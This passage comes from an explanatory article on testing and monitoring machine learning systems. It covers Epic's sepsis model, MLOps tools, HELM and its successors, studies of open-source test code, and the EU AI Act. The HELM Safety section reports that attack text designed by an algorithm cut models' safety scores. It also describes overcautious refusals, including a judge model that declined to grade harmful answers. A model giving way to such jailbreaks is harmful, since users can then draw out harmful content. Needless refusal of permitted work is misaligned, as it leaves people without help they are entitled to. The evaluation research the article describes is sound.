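University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a different definition of sepsis and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened, when a warning is of little use.

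Drift detection would probably not have caught this failure. The fault was in the model's labels from the start, so a hospital that compared each month's data with the first month's could have found no change. The researchers found the fault by comparing the model's alerts with patients' outcomes.

Results also vary between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that in outside tests, the AUC of the sepsis model's first version ranged from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83.

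Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients, so the two could be compared directly. The new version did better at all four systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But when it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% also ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a cut-off that suits one hospital could be wrong for another.

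The hospitals' labels had a weakness similar to the lender's. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so the data left out untreated cases. An alert could also prompt clinicians to order them, which made it more likely that the patient would be labelled as having sepsis and the alert counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version as of August 2025.

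### How many teams monitor their models?

In a 2025–2026 survey by DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, 30% of respondents did not monitor their models in production, and 37% used Prometheus and Grafana, general tools that often track only response times and errors. The survey also found that 48% did not retrain their models (DataTalks.Club, *Machine Learning & MLOps*).

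These figures are rough. DataTalks.Club's *Respondent Demographics* reports 79 respondents for the whole survey, but the organisers don't state how many answered the monitoring question. The published percentages would fit 27 answers, which would put the margin of error on the 30% at about 17 points. Even with all 79, it would be about 10 points. People also chose whether to take part, so they may not be typical. Of those who answered another question, 17% had no models in production, so some of the 30% may have had nothing to monitor.

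## What evaluation and MLOps tools cover

A tool can cover a kind of failure by storing a result that someone else computed, computing the result itself, or blocking a release when the result is bad. Only blocking the release stops a faulty model from reaching customers.

Suppose an analyst at the lender calculates the loan model's false positive rates, 3.5% for group A and 8.8% for group B, and saves them next to its accuracy. The tool stores this fairness result only because the analyst thought to calculate it. If the tool calculated both rates after every training run, nobody would have to remember, but the model would still go live unless a release gate compared the gap with a limit and stopped the deployment. The gate can be a single instruction, such as "if the gap exceeds 5 points, stop with an error", but choosing the limit is harder, as the RISED tests showed.

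### What MLOps tools mostly do

*A Systematic Review of MLOps Tools* (Micallef, Rajenthiram and Gerostathopoulos, 2026) covers 41 academic studies in which researchers built or compared machine learning pipelines, and counts 31 tools. The four that appeared most often were MLflow, which records training runs and their scores; DVC, which keeps versions of datasets; Kubeflow Pipelines, which runs the steps of a pipeline in order; and Amazon SageMaker, a paid service that bundles many of these jobs. Across all the studies, tools most often covered experiment tracking, followed by orchestration, which is the job Kubeflow Pipelines does. They least often covered runtime monitoring and feature stores, which hold prepared input variables for models.

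No tool covered the whole process, so teams combine several, and the result of a fairness check can easily fail to reach the next tool. For example, if one tool computes the gap between groups and another deploys the model, the gap won't block deployment until someone connects the two.

The studies credited only one tool, Evidently, with built-in drift detection, and one 2023 study found that it worked only on tabular data. This limitation may have changed since. Micallef and colleagues recorded only what each study reported using, so their finding doesn't show that SageMaker lacks a drift monitor.

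The review sorts tools by stage of development, not by kind of failure, so a tool that measures accuracy and one that simulates attacks could both count as covering "testing". Its discussion of security is mostly about access control. For example, MLflow has no role-based permissions, while SageMaker does. Permissions can stop an outsider from replacing the loan model, but they can't stop an applicant from editing a form until the model approves it.

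The search was also narrow. Google Scholar returned 9,100 results in February 2025. The team screened the first 96 papers, kept 27, and found another 14 by following citations. They left out general-purpose software such as Jenkins, which many companies use to build and release programs and may well use for release gates. They also warn that the studies tended to report benefits in more detail than limitations.

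### MLflow's default report on the loan model

MLflow can compute results as well as store them. MLflow's *Model Evaluation* lists the measures that its evaluation function generates automatically for a classifier. If every flagged applicant has a forecast of exactly 80% and everyone else 2%, the loan model's results are:

| Default measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% |
| Precision | 60% |
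| Recall, another name for the true positive rate | 60% |
| F1 score | 60% |
| AUC | 0.78 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.40 or 0.62, depending on how the software joins the points |
| Log loss | 0.252 |
| Brier score | 0.067 |
| Confusion matrix | 600 true positives, 400 false negatives, 400 false positives, 8,600 true negatives |

The list also includes a classification report, which is a large improvement on accuracy alone because the recall shows that the model misses 40% of defaulters. The log loss and Brier score both respond to miscalibration, but a reader who sees only 0.252 and 0.067 can't tell that the model is overconfident, because a calibrated model that separated applicants less well could have the same scores.

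The listed measures don't compare groups. The lender could run the evaluation once for each group, which would reveal the difference in accuracy (93.6% for A and 85.6% for B). The Brier scores would be harder to interpret:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.054 | 0.120 |
| Brier score if everyone got the group's base rate as a forecast | 0.074 | 0.148 |
| Part of the model's Brier score due to miscalibration | 0.003 | 0.011 |
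| ECE | 3.0% | 9.2% |

Group B's Brier score is more than twice group A's, but miscalibration accounts for only about a ninth of the gap. Most of the rest arises because more people in B default, which makes their outcomes harder to predict. The expected calibration error shows the miscalibration more clearly, but the lender would have to add that metric.

MLflow can do this with a custom function, which, according to MLflow's published source code, can use the input data, the model's outputs and other metrics. A few lines of code could calculate the ECE for each group or the 99th percentile of the lender's recorded response times. "Available if configured" is therefore a weak description, because a tool that accepts any code can in principle measure almost anything, provided the user knows what to measure.

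### HELM's seven metrics

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) built HELM to measure several properties of language models in a standard test. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) observed that earlier collections of language tests, including EleutherAI's evaluation harness, usually scored each dataset by accuracy alone. For HELM, they chose 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news, and seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

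HELM measured 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric. Eight of the missing 14 are bias and toxicity in four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model writes no text to examine. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness in two summarisation scenarios. An article has many acceptable summaries, so it is hard to say how a change in the article should change the score.

For Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. Earlier work had tested the average model on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96.0%. Including 26 further scenarios on narrower topics, the project required 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of graphics processor time for open ones.

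**Calibration.** HELM calculated ECE with ten bins, each holding the same number of predictions. It also measured accuracy on the 10% of cases where the model was most confident, and the average accuracy as that share varied from 0 to 100%. HELM is built for language models and can't run the lender's model, but these formulas work on any classifier's results. The loan model would get an ECE of 4.2%, an accuracy of 95.6% on its most confident tenth and an average accuracy of 95.4%. Unlike MLflow's default scores, the ECE shows directly that the probabilities are off, but it doesn't show the gap between groups A and B.

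**Robustness.** HELM ran invariance tests like CheckList's, with harmless changes such as common misspellings or different capitalization. It scored each input by the model's worst result across the versions. Suppose the lender's language model reads 90 of 100 letters correctly, but fails on three of those 90 when they contain misspellings and on another four when the capitalization changes. Its average accuracy over the three versions is 87.7%, but its worst-case accuracy is 83%, because it reads only 83 letters correctly in all three versions.

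Some models lost far more than that. On questions about stories, TNLG v2, a model by Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-highest accuracy at 72.6%, but scored 38.9% on the altered versions. For two scenarios, HELM also used edited texts whose correct answer had changed, to check that a model's answer changed too.

**Fairness.** HELM used the same method but rewrote Standard American English to resemble African American English, or replaced words that indicate race or gender, and again took the worst result. Like other tests with paired inputs, this test doesn't require a record of who wrote the text. However, the altered texts start from one group's writing, so they miss differences in what people write about or how they structure it.

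HELM compared accuracy between groups directly when the data recorded them. Meta's OPT model used 1.506 bits per byte to encode tweets in White English and 2.114 for tweets in African American English. The second figure is 40% higher, which means the model was much worse at predicting the tweets in African American English.

**Efficiency.** HELM estimated each model's response time from the lengths of the prompt and the answer, much like the formula given earlier. One version used the provider's own hardware and software but removed the variation caused by other traffic. The other assumed the same optimised equipment for every model. Both make models easier to compare, but they leave out the delays users experience when traffic is heavy. If a crowded server had caused the lender's 200 two-second responses, HELM's estimates would not have shown the delay.

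HELM also estimated the energy used in training by multiplying the number of processors by their average power, the training time and a factor of 1.1 for cooling and other overheads. By this formula, training on a thousand processors that each draw 0.4 kilowatts for 30 days would use about 317,000 kilowatt-hours. The developers of some commercial models had not published enough information to make the estimate.

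**Security** is not one of HELM's seven metrics. Liang and colleagues included only properties that a tester can measure from a model's outputs, without knowing how the developer built it or what system surrounds it. They excluded resistance to attack because testing it takes many queries adapted to each model, which was not feasible for 30 models. HELM's worst-case score therefore covers a short, fixed list of harmless changes to the input, without searching for changes that would make a model fail.

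### What the later leaderboards dropped

A year later, the Stanford team replaced this design with a cheaper one, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023). They removed the altered texts because the robustness and fairness scores had followed accuracy closely, and calibration because many newer models no longer exposed their probabilities. They also chose the example questions in each prompt once instead of three times, and used at most 1,000 cases per scenario. For a model with 80% accuracy, 1,000 cases leave a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

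The first reason is weaker than it sounds. Part of the correlation is built in, since a model that gets few ordinary questions right can't get many altered ones right either. The correlation across 30 models also has exceptions, such as TNLG v2, which dropped 34 points on story questions. A buyer who chose that model from an accuracy ranking would not have known about that drop. Liang and colleagues add that the correlation held for the simple measures they had defined, so better measures might have revealed more.

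The second reason was only a partial obstacle in practice. Testers can still ask a model to state its confidence, or repeat a question and compare the answers, though this takes extra queries.

HELM Lite ranked models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over scenarios. This avoids adding up scores on different scales. But a model that beats every other model by 0.1 points gets the same 100% as one that beats them by 30, and adding a weak model to the list raises the other models' rates.

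HELM Capabilities replaced HELM Lite in March 2025, according to the wiki page *HELM Benchmark* (systems-analysis.ru). The five tests in HELM Capabilities cover general knowledge, science, following instructions, conversation and mathematics, and the main metric for each measures correctness or answer quality. *Recent Releases of helm* (Ecosyste.ms), a copy of the project's release notes, lists the same five tests. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) ranks models by mean score, and the best openly available model scored 0.786.

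### HELM Safety

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is a separate Stanford leaderboard for harmful behaviour. It covers 24 language models, tested on five existing benchmarks. One uses multiple-choice questions that can elicit stereotyped answers, such as whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb when the text doesn't contain the answer. Three consist of harmful requests or recorded attempts to provoke harmful answers. The fifth also tests for needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to "kill" a computer process.

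Two language models judged all the answers except those to multiple-choice questions. Such judges can fail on the answers that matter most. When the team tested possible judges on harmful answers from a model called DBRX, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a usable verdict for only 72.8% of them, mostly because it refused to grade the rest. Dropping the ungraded answers would have made DBRX look safer than it was. The team chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which gave usable verdicts for nearly all of the answers.

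Kaiyom and colleagues also tested nine models on the same kind of harmful request with text added that an algorithm had designed to break through safeguards. Scores fell by 26% on average:

| Model | Plain harmful requests | With attack text added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.829 | 0.622 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 |

A higher score means safer answers. These models are long out of date, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a score on plain requests as a measure of security. The attacks were prepared in advance, not adapted to each model, so even the second column is an upper limit on how well the models would resist a determined attacker.

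HELM Safety's overall score is the mean of its five benchmark scores, so it can hide a serious weakness on one of them. Kaiyom and colleagues state that HELM Safety can't be used to certify any model as safe, and they expect even the best performers to behave unsafely at times.

### Maintenance mode

HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers now maintain the software when they have time, but they will not add new features or leaderboard results. The code and old results remain public, and anyone may copy and continue the project under its open licence.

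HELM's core software will probably keep working for some time, but many tests depend on outside services that can change or disappear. HELM therefore advises users to check that a test still works before relying on it. As of July 2026, the latest releases of the HELM Safety and HELM Capabilities leaderboards dated from November 24, 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. The project's front page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still offers metrics beyond accuracy, such as efficiency, bias and toxicity, but a team that wants them for a new model has to run the tests itself.

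### Coverage by kind of failure

The table compares MLflow's default evaluation of a classifier with four versions of HELM. "Default" means a standard run produces a measure, "if configured" means the user must supply data or code to get one, and "absent" means the published design doesn't include one.

| Tool and date of its description | Robustness | Calibration | Fairness | Security | Efficiency |
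|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow, classifier evaluation (undated) | If configured: changed test data | Default: log loss and Brier score, but no ECE | If configured: a run or function for each group | If configured: attacked inputs from another tool | If configured: recorded response times |
| HELM, original version (2022) | Default: misspellings and similar changes | Default: ECE, if the model gives probabilities | Default: altered dialect, race and gender, plus some group comparisons | Absent | Default: estimated response time |
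| HELM Lite (December 2023) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not part of the ranking |
| HELM Safety (November 2024) | Absent | Absent | Default: stereotypes only | Default: fixed attacks only | Not part of the score |
| HELM Capabilities (2025) | Not a main metric | Not a main metric | Not a main metric | Not a main metric | Not a main metric |

A tool's default measure can still be weak. For example, HELM Safety's stereotype questions are of little use for checking whether a model that screens loan applications makes more mistakes with one group than another. The HELM versions also only provide scores, and the developer decides whether a score should block a release.

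A tool can cover both calibration and subgroup comparisons without checking calibration by subgroup. The original HELM measured calibration over all cases and compared groups by accuracy, but did not compare their calibration. In MLflow, the user has to add that comparison. A report on the loan model with default settings would therefore miss group B's ECE of 9.2%, even though the lender has all the data needed to calculate it.

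The original HELM and HELM Safety also don't measure how much computation a hostile prompt can cause. The original HELM estimated response times for ordinary prompts, and HELM Safety scores whether the response to an attack is harmful, not how long it is. If a prompt made a model write 50,000 tokens of harmless text, HELM Safety would score the response as safe.

Specialist tools fill some of these gaps. Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 compare results across groups, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox generates attacks on classifiers, and garak and PyRIT send hostile prompts to language models. A team still has to decide which groups and attacks matter, and connect the results to a release gate. It should also check when each tool was last updated, because a model can pass every test in an unmaintained attack library and still fail against newer attacks.

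### The OECD catalogue

A much larger collection of tools shows a similar imbalance. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, keeps a public catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examined all 938 entries it held on July 17, 2025. The entries include software, checklists, training courses and 24 certification schemes that award a mark of trust or quality.

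Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness, and these three accounted for most of the software. Far fewer entries dealt with security or explainability, and very few with environmental sustainability, which includes energy use. Checklists and other guidance on security were also scarce, so a lender would have more trouble finding a standard way to write a threat model than finding a bias checklist.

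Papademas and colleagues suggest that the tools that exist are those that are easiest to build or most in demand. Software can compare error rates in the same way for many models, while a realistic attack depends on what an attacker wants and can change in each system. Regulators and the public have also pressed developers harder about bias than about attacks. Both explanations are plausible, but counting tools can't test them.

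The count has other limits, some of which the team points out. They used the OECD's labels without checking them, and the catalogue reflects the OECD's choices about what to include. Security specialists may publish their tools elsewhere, without describing them as tools for trustworthy AI. Each entry counts once, however widely it is used. The OECD's categories also don't match the five kinds of failure. Calibration has no category of its own, and a tool that cuts response times would not necessarily count under sustainability.

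The certification schemes concentrate on testing finished models and monitoring them in use, and cover design and data collection much less. This is consistent with Micallef and colleagues' finding that MLOps tools rarely covered monitoring, because a scheme can require a company to monitor its model without supplying the software to do it. An audit of a finished model may come too late for some faults, such as the poorly chosen labels in Epic's sepsis model.

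## What development teams test in practice

To find out what teams test, two groups of researchers have studied the test code that developers publish. You can't learn much about this from the range of available tools, because a lender can install a fairness library and never run it.

### Tests in 398 open-source projects

In *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues examined 398 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub whose developers train their own models. Each project had at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users) and 100 recorded changes, which kept out most toy projects. The team filtered Python files by name, folder and content, then used a language model to pick out those that test machine learning. This left 2,018 files from only 146 projects. The other 252 may still contain tests, because the two steps together kept only about 34 of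 48 real test files in hand-checked samples.

A second language model then gave each file one label for its main kind of test. The most common labels, and some rare ones, were:

| Main kind of test | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke test: does the code run without crashing? | 933 | 46.2% |
| Rule-based check: does the output fit a fixed rule or match a saved result? | 369 | 18.3% |
| Black-box test: do given inputs produce the expected outputs? | 210 | 10.4% |
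| Domain-specific cases, written from expert knowledge | 174 | 8.6% |
| Metamorphic test | 67 | 3.3% |
| Fuzz test: do random inputs cause errors? | 4 | 0.2% |
| Adversarial test | 1 | 0.05% |

No file received the label for neuron coverage.

A smoke test for the lender might train the loan model on 50 invented applicants and check that it returns a number between 0 and 1 for each, which even a useless model would do. Some smoke tests check a little more. For example, DeepChem, a drug discovery library, trains a network on a small dataset and requires an AUC of at least 0.9 on the same data. Passing shows that the network can learn, but not how well it performs on new molecules.

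Many of the metamorphic tests may also have little to do with robustness. In the example Cannavale and colleagues give, a test from the language library GluonNLP swaps the rows and columns of the input and checks that the output is the same once swapped back. This catches mistakes in how the code arranges data. CheckList's invariance tests, by contrast, change the text itself, for example by adding typos.

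The study's main weakness is its labels. Two of the researchers labelled 35 files, and the language model's labels matched theirs for only 17 (49%). With so few files, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 32% to 65%. The researchers consider the 18 disagreements reasonable alternative readings. For example, one file checks a network's internal weights against a formula, which they labelled a white-box test and the language model labelled a rule-based check.

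They also argue that individual errors matter little across 2,018 files. That holds for random errors, but if the language model consistently prefers one label to another, a larger sample won't correct the bias. In a hand-checked sample, about 31% of the files accepted by the earlier filtering step did not test machine learning, which suggests that roughly 600 of the 2,018 don't belong in the count. Ordinary software tests among them would probably be labelled "smoke" or "rule-based", which would inflate those shares. Giving each file only one label also hides any second kind of test in it.

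The libraries imported by the test files provide evidence that doesn't depend on the labels. General-purpose software dominates, with the numerical library NumPy making up 28.9% of imports and the test runner PyTest 10.3%. Deepchecks and Giskard, two tools made for testing models, did not appear. TextAttack, which generates attacks on language models, had 43 imports. LangSmith had 244, all from a single project, MLflow. Specialist tools are therefore rare in this code. Import counts don't measure how many developers write advanced tests by hand, as GluonNLP's did.

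### What practitioners report

Cannavale and colleagues also began a survey in August 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They turned away 170 people who knew too little about testing machine learning and discarded 31 of the 131 completed questionnaires for failed attention checks or poor answers. Half of the remaining 100 respondents were developers, and 47 had worked with machine learning for two years or less.

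| Kind of test | Respondents who knew of it | Respondents who used it at least about once a month | Share of test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 94% | 84% | 46.2% |
| Black-box | 97% | 84% | 10.4% |
| Metamorphic | 94% | 75% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial | 91% | 59% | 0.05% |

The survey and code findings on metamorphic tests could be compatible. If every team had one metamorphic test file out of 30, every team would use metamorphic tests, yet only 3.3% of test files would be metamorphic. This explanation doesn't work as well for adversarial tests, since the researchers found only one such file. Respondents may run these tests on private systems or count any unusual input as an attack. The awareness figures are also higher than they would be for developers in general, because the researchers screened out people who didn't know the subject.

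The survey asked people who rarely or never use specialist tools for their reasons, and they could choose several:

- 40% prefer custom checks with tools they already use.
- 36% find that specialist tools fit poorly with their software or way of working.
- 34% lack support from their organisation.
- 30% consider the tools too costly or laborious to integrate.
- 18% don't know of a suitable tool.

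One respondent's team writes its own testing tools "to avoid uncontrollable dependencies".

Cannavale and colleagues conclude that developers avoid specialist tools by choice rather than from lack of awareness, but their figures only partly support this. In their survey, 33% of respondents had heard of Giskard and 29% of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and about half of those who had heard of each tool had never used it. Respondents who had never heard of a tool can hardly have rejected it as a poor fit. They may have been content with their own checks and so not cited lack of awareness as a reason.

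Custom checks can be adequate. The lender needs only a few lines of code to compare false positive rates between groups A and B. Writing its own attacks would be harder, since even researchers who designed defences often tested them with attacks that were too weak.

Some obstacles would remain even with better tools. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that exhaustive testing takes too much computing, 77% agreed that clear and reliable test oracles are missing, and 69% had difficulty balancing accuracy, robustness and fairness. One respondent complained of pressure from stakeholders who expect a clear pass or fail.

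### What "efficiency" and "fairness" tests contained

This study classifies tests by how they work, not by which property they measure. A comparison of error rates between groups could count as rule-based or domain-specific, so the figures don't show how often developers test fairness.

For *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023, revised 2024), Openja, Khomh and colleagues read a sample of 1,588 test cases from 11 open-source projects, including the self-driving system Apollo, the speech recogniser DeepSpeech and the document archive paperless-ng. They identified 17 properties that the tests checked. Tests of correctness, consistency and efficiency appeared in at least 90% of the projects. Fairness tests made up at most 6.3% of any project's tests, and security and privacy tests at most 6.5%. Tests of uncertainty appeared only in computer vision projects (about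 2% of tests) and application platforms (0.3%).

The names of the properties can mislead, because the tests often checked something narrower than the name suggests:

| Property | What the tests did | What similar tests would miss in the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Timed a calculation, or recorded memory use | The slowest 1% of requests under real traffic |
| Bias and fairness | Often checked for overfitting | Different error rates for groups A and B |
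| Security and privacy | Checked encryption, access rights and handling of phishing emails | Applicants who edit their forms to get past the model |
| Uncertainty | Checked methods for combining uncertain evidence | Whether 20% of applicants with a 20% forecast default |

One efficiency test runs a calculation on many inputs and logs how long it takes. Another runs a benchmark while a second program records memory use and saves the result to a file. As printed, neither test compares its result with a limit, so neither can fail because the code is inefficient, and someone has to read the results to notice a problem. Efficiency tests were more common in code that prepares input data (19.4%) and in shared helper code (17.3%) than in deployment code (3.6%), so a project can test efficiency often without measuring how long its users wait.

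"Bias" has at least three meanings in machine learning. It can mean unfair treatment of a group. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that leads a learning method to prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. A bias parameter is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs.

Openja and colleagues counted tests for overfitting and underfitting as fairness tests because they concern inductive bias. These tests were most frequent in DeepChem, the project with the highest share of "fairness" tests. The fairness category also includes tests that switch bias parameters on and off in parts of a network. The loan model could pass all these tests despite its unequal false positive rates. Tests that compare groups of people must therefore be even rarer than the published percentages suggest.

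A similar problem affects "data poisoning", which the study lists among the properties tested in at least 90% of projects. The examples it gives are about coping with errors in the training data, which need not involve an attacker. Many of these tests would count as robustness tests by the definitions used here, so the 90% figure does not necessarily conflict with the single adversarial file in the later study.

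The percentages come from only 11 projects, so they are at best a rough guide to open-source software. The paper also gives some inconsistent figures, such as 0.9% in one place and 2% in another for the share of security and privacy tests in application platforms. The descriptions of individual tests are more informative than the totals.

### Testing that public code does not show

Much testing happens outside a project's test files. Data scientists often evaluate models in notebooks, documents that mix code with its results, and Cannavale and colleagues note that developers put testing logic directly into notebooks, scripts and pipelines. Their search started from files with typical test names or in typical test folders, so it would miss a notebook in which the lender's analyst compares groups A and B. That comparison would still be a test, but the team may forget to repeat it when the model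 changes.

Some tests can't be public because they need data that must be kept private, such as the records of real applicants needed to test the loan model for fairness. A general-purpose library has no applicants, so its developers can check that a fairness function calculates correctly but not whether a bank's model is fair. Almost half of the 146 projects with test files were general data science or machine learning software. Cannavale and colleagues also point out that companies in safety-critical fields such as car-making often test more rigorously than open-source projects do.

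Outside audits would also not appear in developers' own test files. Through such audits, researchers and journalists found the faults in the health-cost algorithm, COMPAS and Epic's sepsis model by comparing predictions with people's records.

Studying open-source code could also make testing look more common than it is. The 398 projects were popular and well maintained, and anyone could inspect their code. A model that one analyst built for internal use may have no automated tests. The two studies are good evidence that open-source developers rarely automate tests of fairness or resistance to attack, but weaker evidence about how often companies run such tests at all.

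### What AI developers report at release

Companies that build large AI models don't publish all their internal tests, but they announce selected results with new models. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks cited in announcements of 139 models from 2025, built by 11 developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. Announcements for 112 of the models cited at least one benchmark, and together they cited 231 different ones.

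None of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, potential harms or safety, according to Baack and colleagues. For example, none measured resistance to prompt injection or examined how a model portrays race and gender. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks at least partly tested mathematics. The researchers sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories by what their creators claimed to measure, none of which was for calibration, speed or cost. Developers sometimes described a benchmark differently from its creators. For instance, xAI presented the coding test LiveCodeBench as a measure of "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

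The announcements are also hard to compare because most benchmarks (146, or 63.2% of the total) were used by only one developer. Even the most common benchmark, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

Developers sometimes keep citing a benchmark after researchers report errors in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the announcements came after that report.

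Baack and colleagues' finding concerns what companies choose to advertise. They deliberately left out model cards, the more technical documents in which developers usually report safety tests, so the finding doesn't show that developers skip these tests. A customer who reads only the announcement will learn how well a model solves mathematics problems, but not how easily an injected instruction can take it over.

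### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make some tests compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the loan model would be covered. Article 9 requires the provider, which is the lender if it built the model itself, to define suitable metrics and thresholds and then test the system against them before putting it into use.

| Property | What the Act requires for high-risk systems |
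|---|---|
| Accuracy | An appropriate level, with the level and the metrics stated in the instructions for use |
| Robustness | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Calibration | No explicit requirement |
| Fairness | Examination of training, validation and test data for possible biases, and measures against them |
| Security | Protection against attacks, including, where appropriate, poisoned data and adversarial inputs |
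| Efficiency | No limit on response time, cost or energy use, but the instructions must state the computing resources needed |

The Act sets no numerical limits for any of these. Technical standards can add detail, but the lender would still have to decide whether 92% accuracy is appropriate. For credit scoring, the provider also checks its own compliance, and no outside body is involved.

The duty to examine data for bias would not necessarily expose the loan model's unequal errors. The lender could find that only a fifth of its records come from group B and still not compare false positive rates. The Act's documentation rules help somewhat, because they require accuracy figures for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. If A and B count as such groups, the lender would have to record the model's accuracy for each. Those figures would show a gap in accuracy,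 but not how many good borrowers the model rejects in each group.

Calibration might still count as part of accuracy in the European Commission's broad sense, at least if the lender uses the model's probabilities to set interest rates. But no one could tell from a declared accuracy of 92% that the model is overconfident.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Until December 2027, the lender can decide which of these tests to run, unless banking or discrimination law already requires them.
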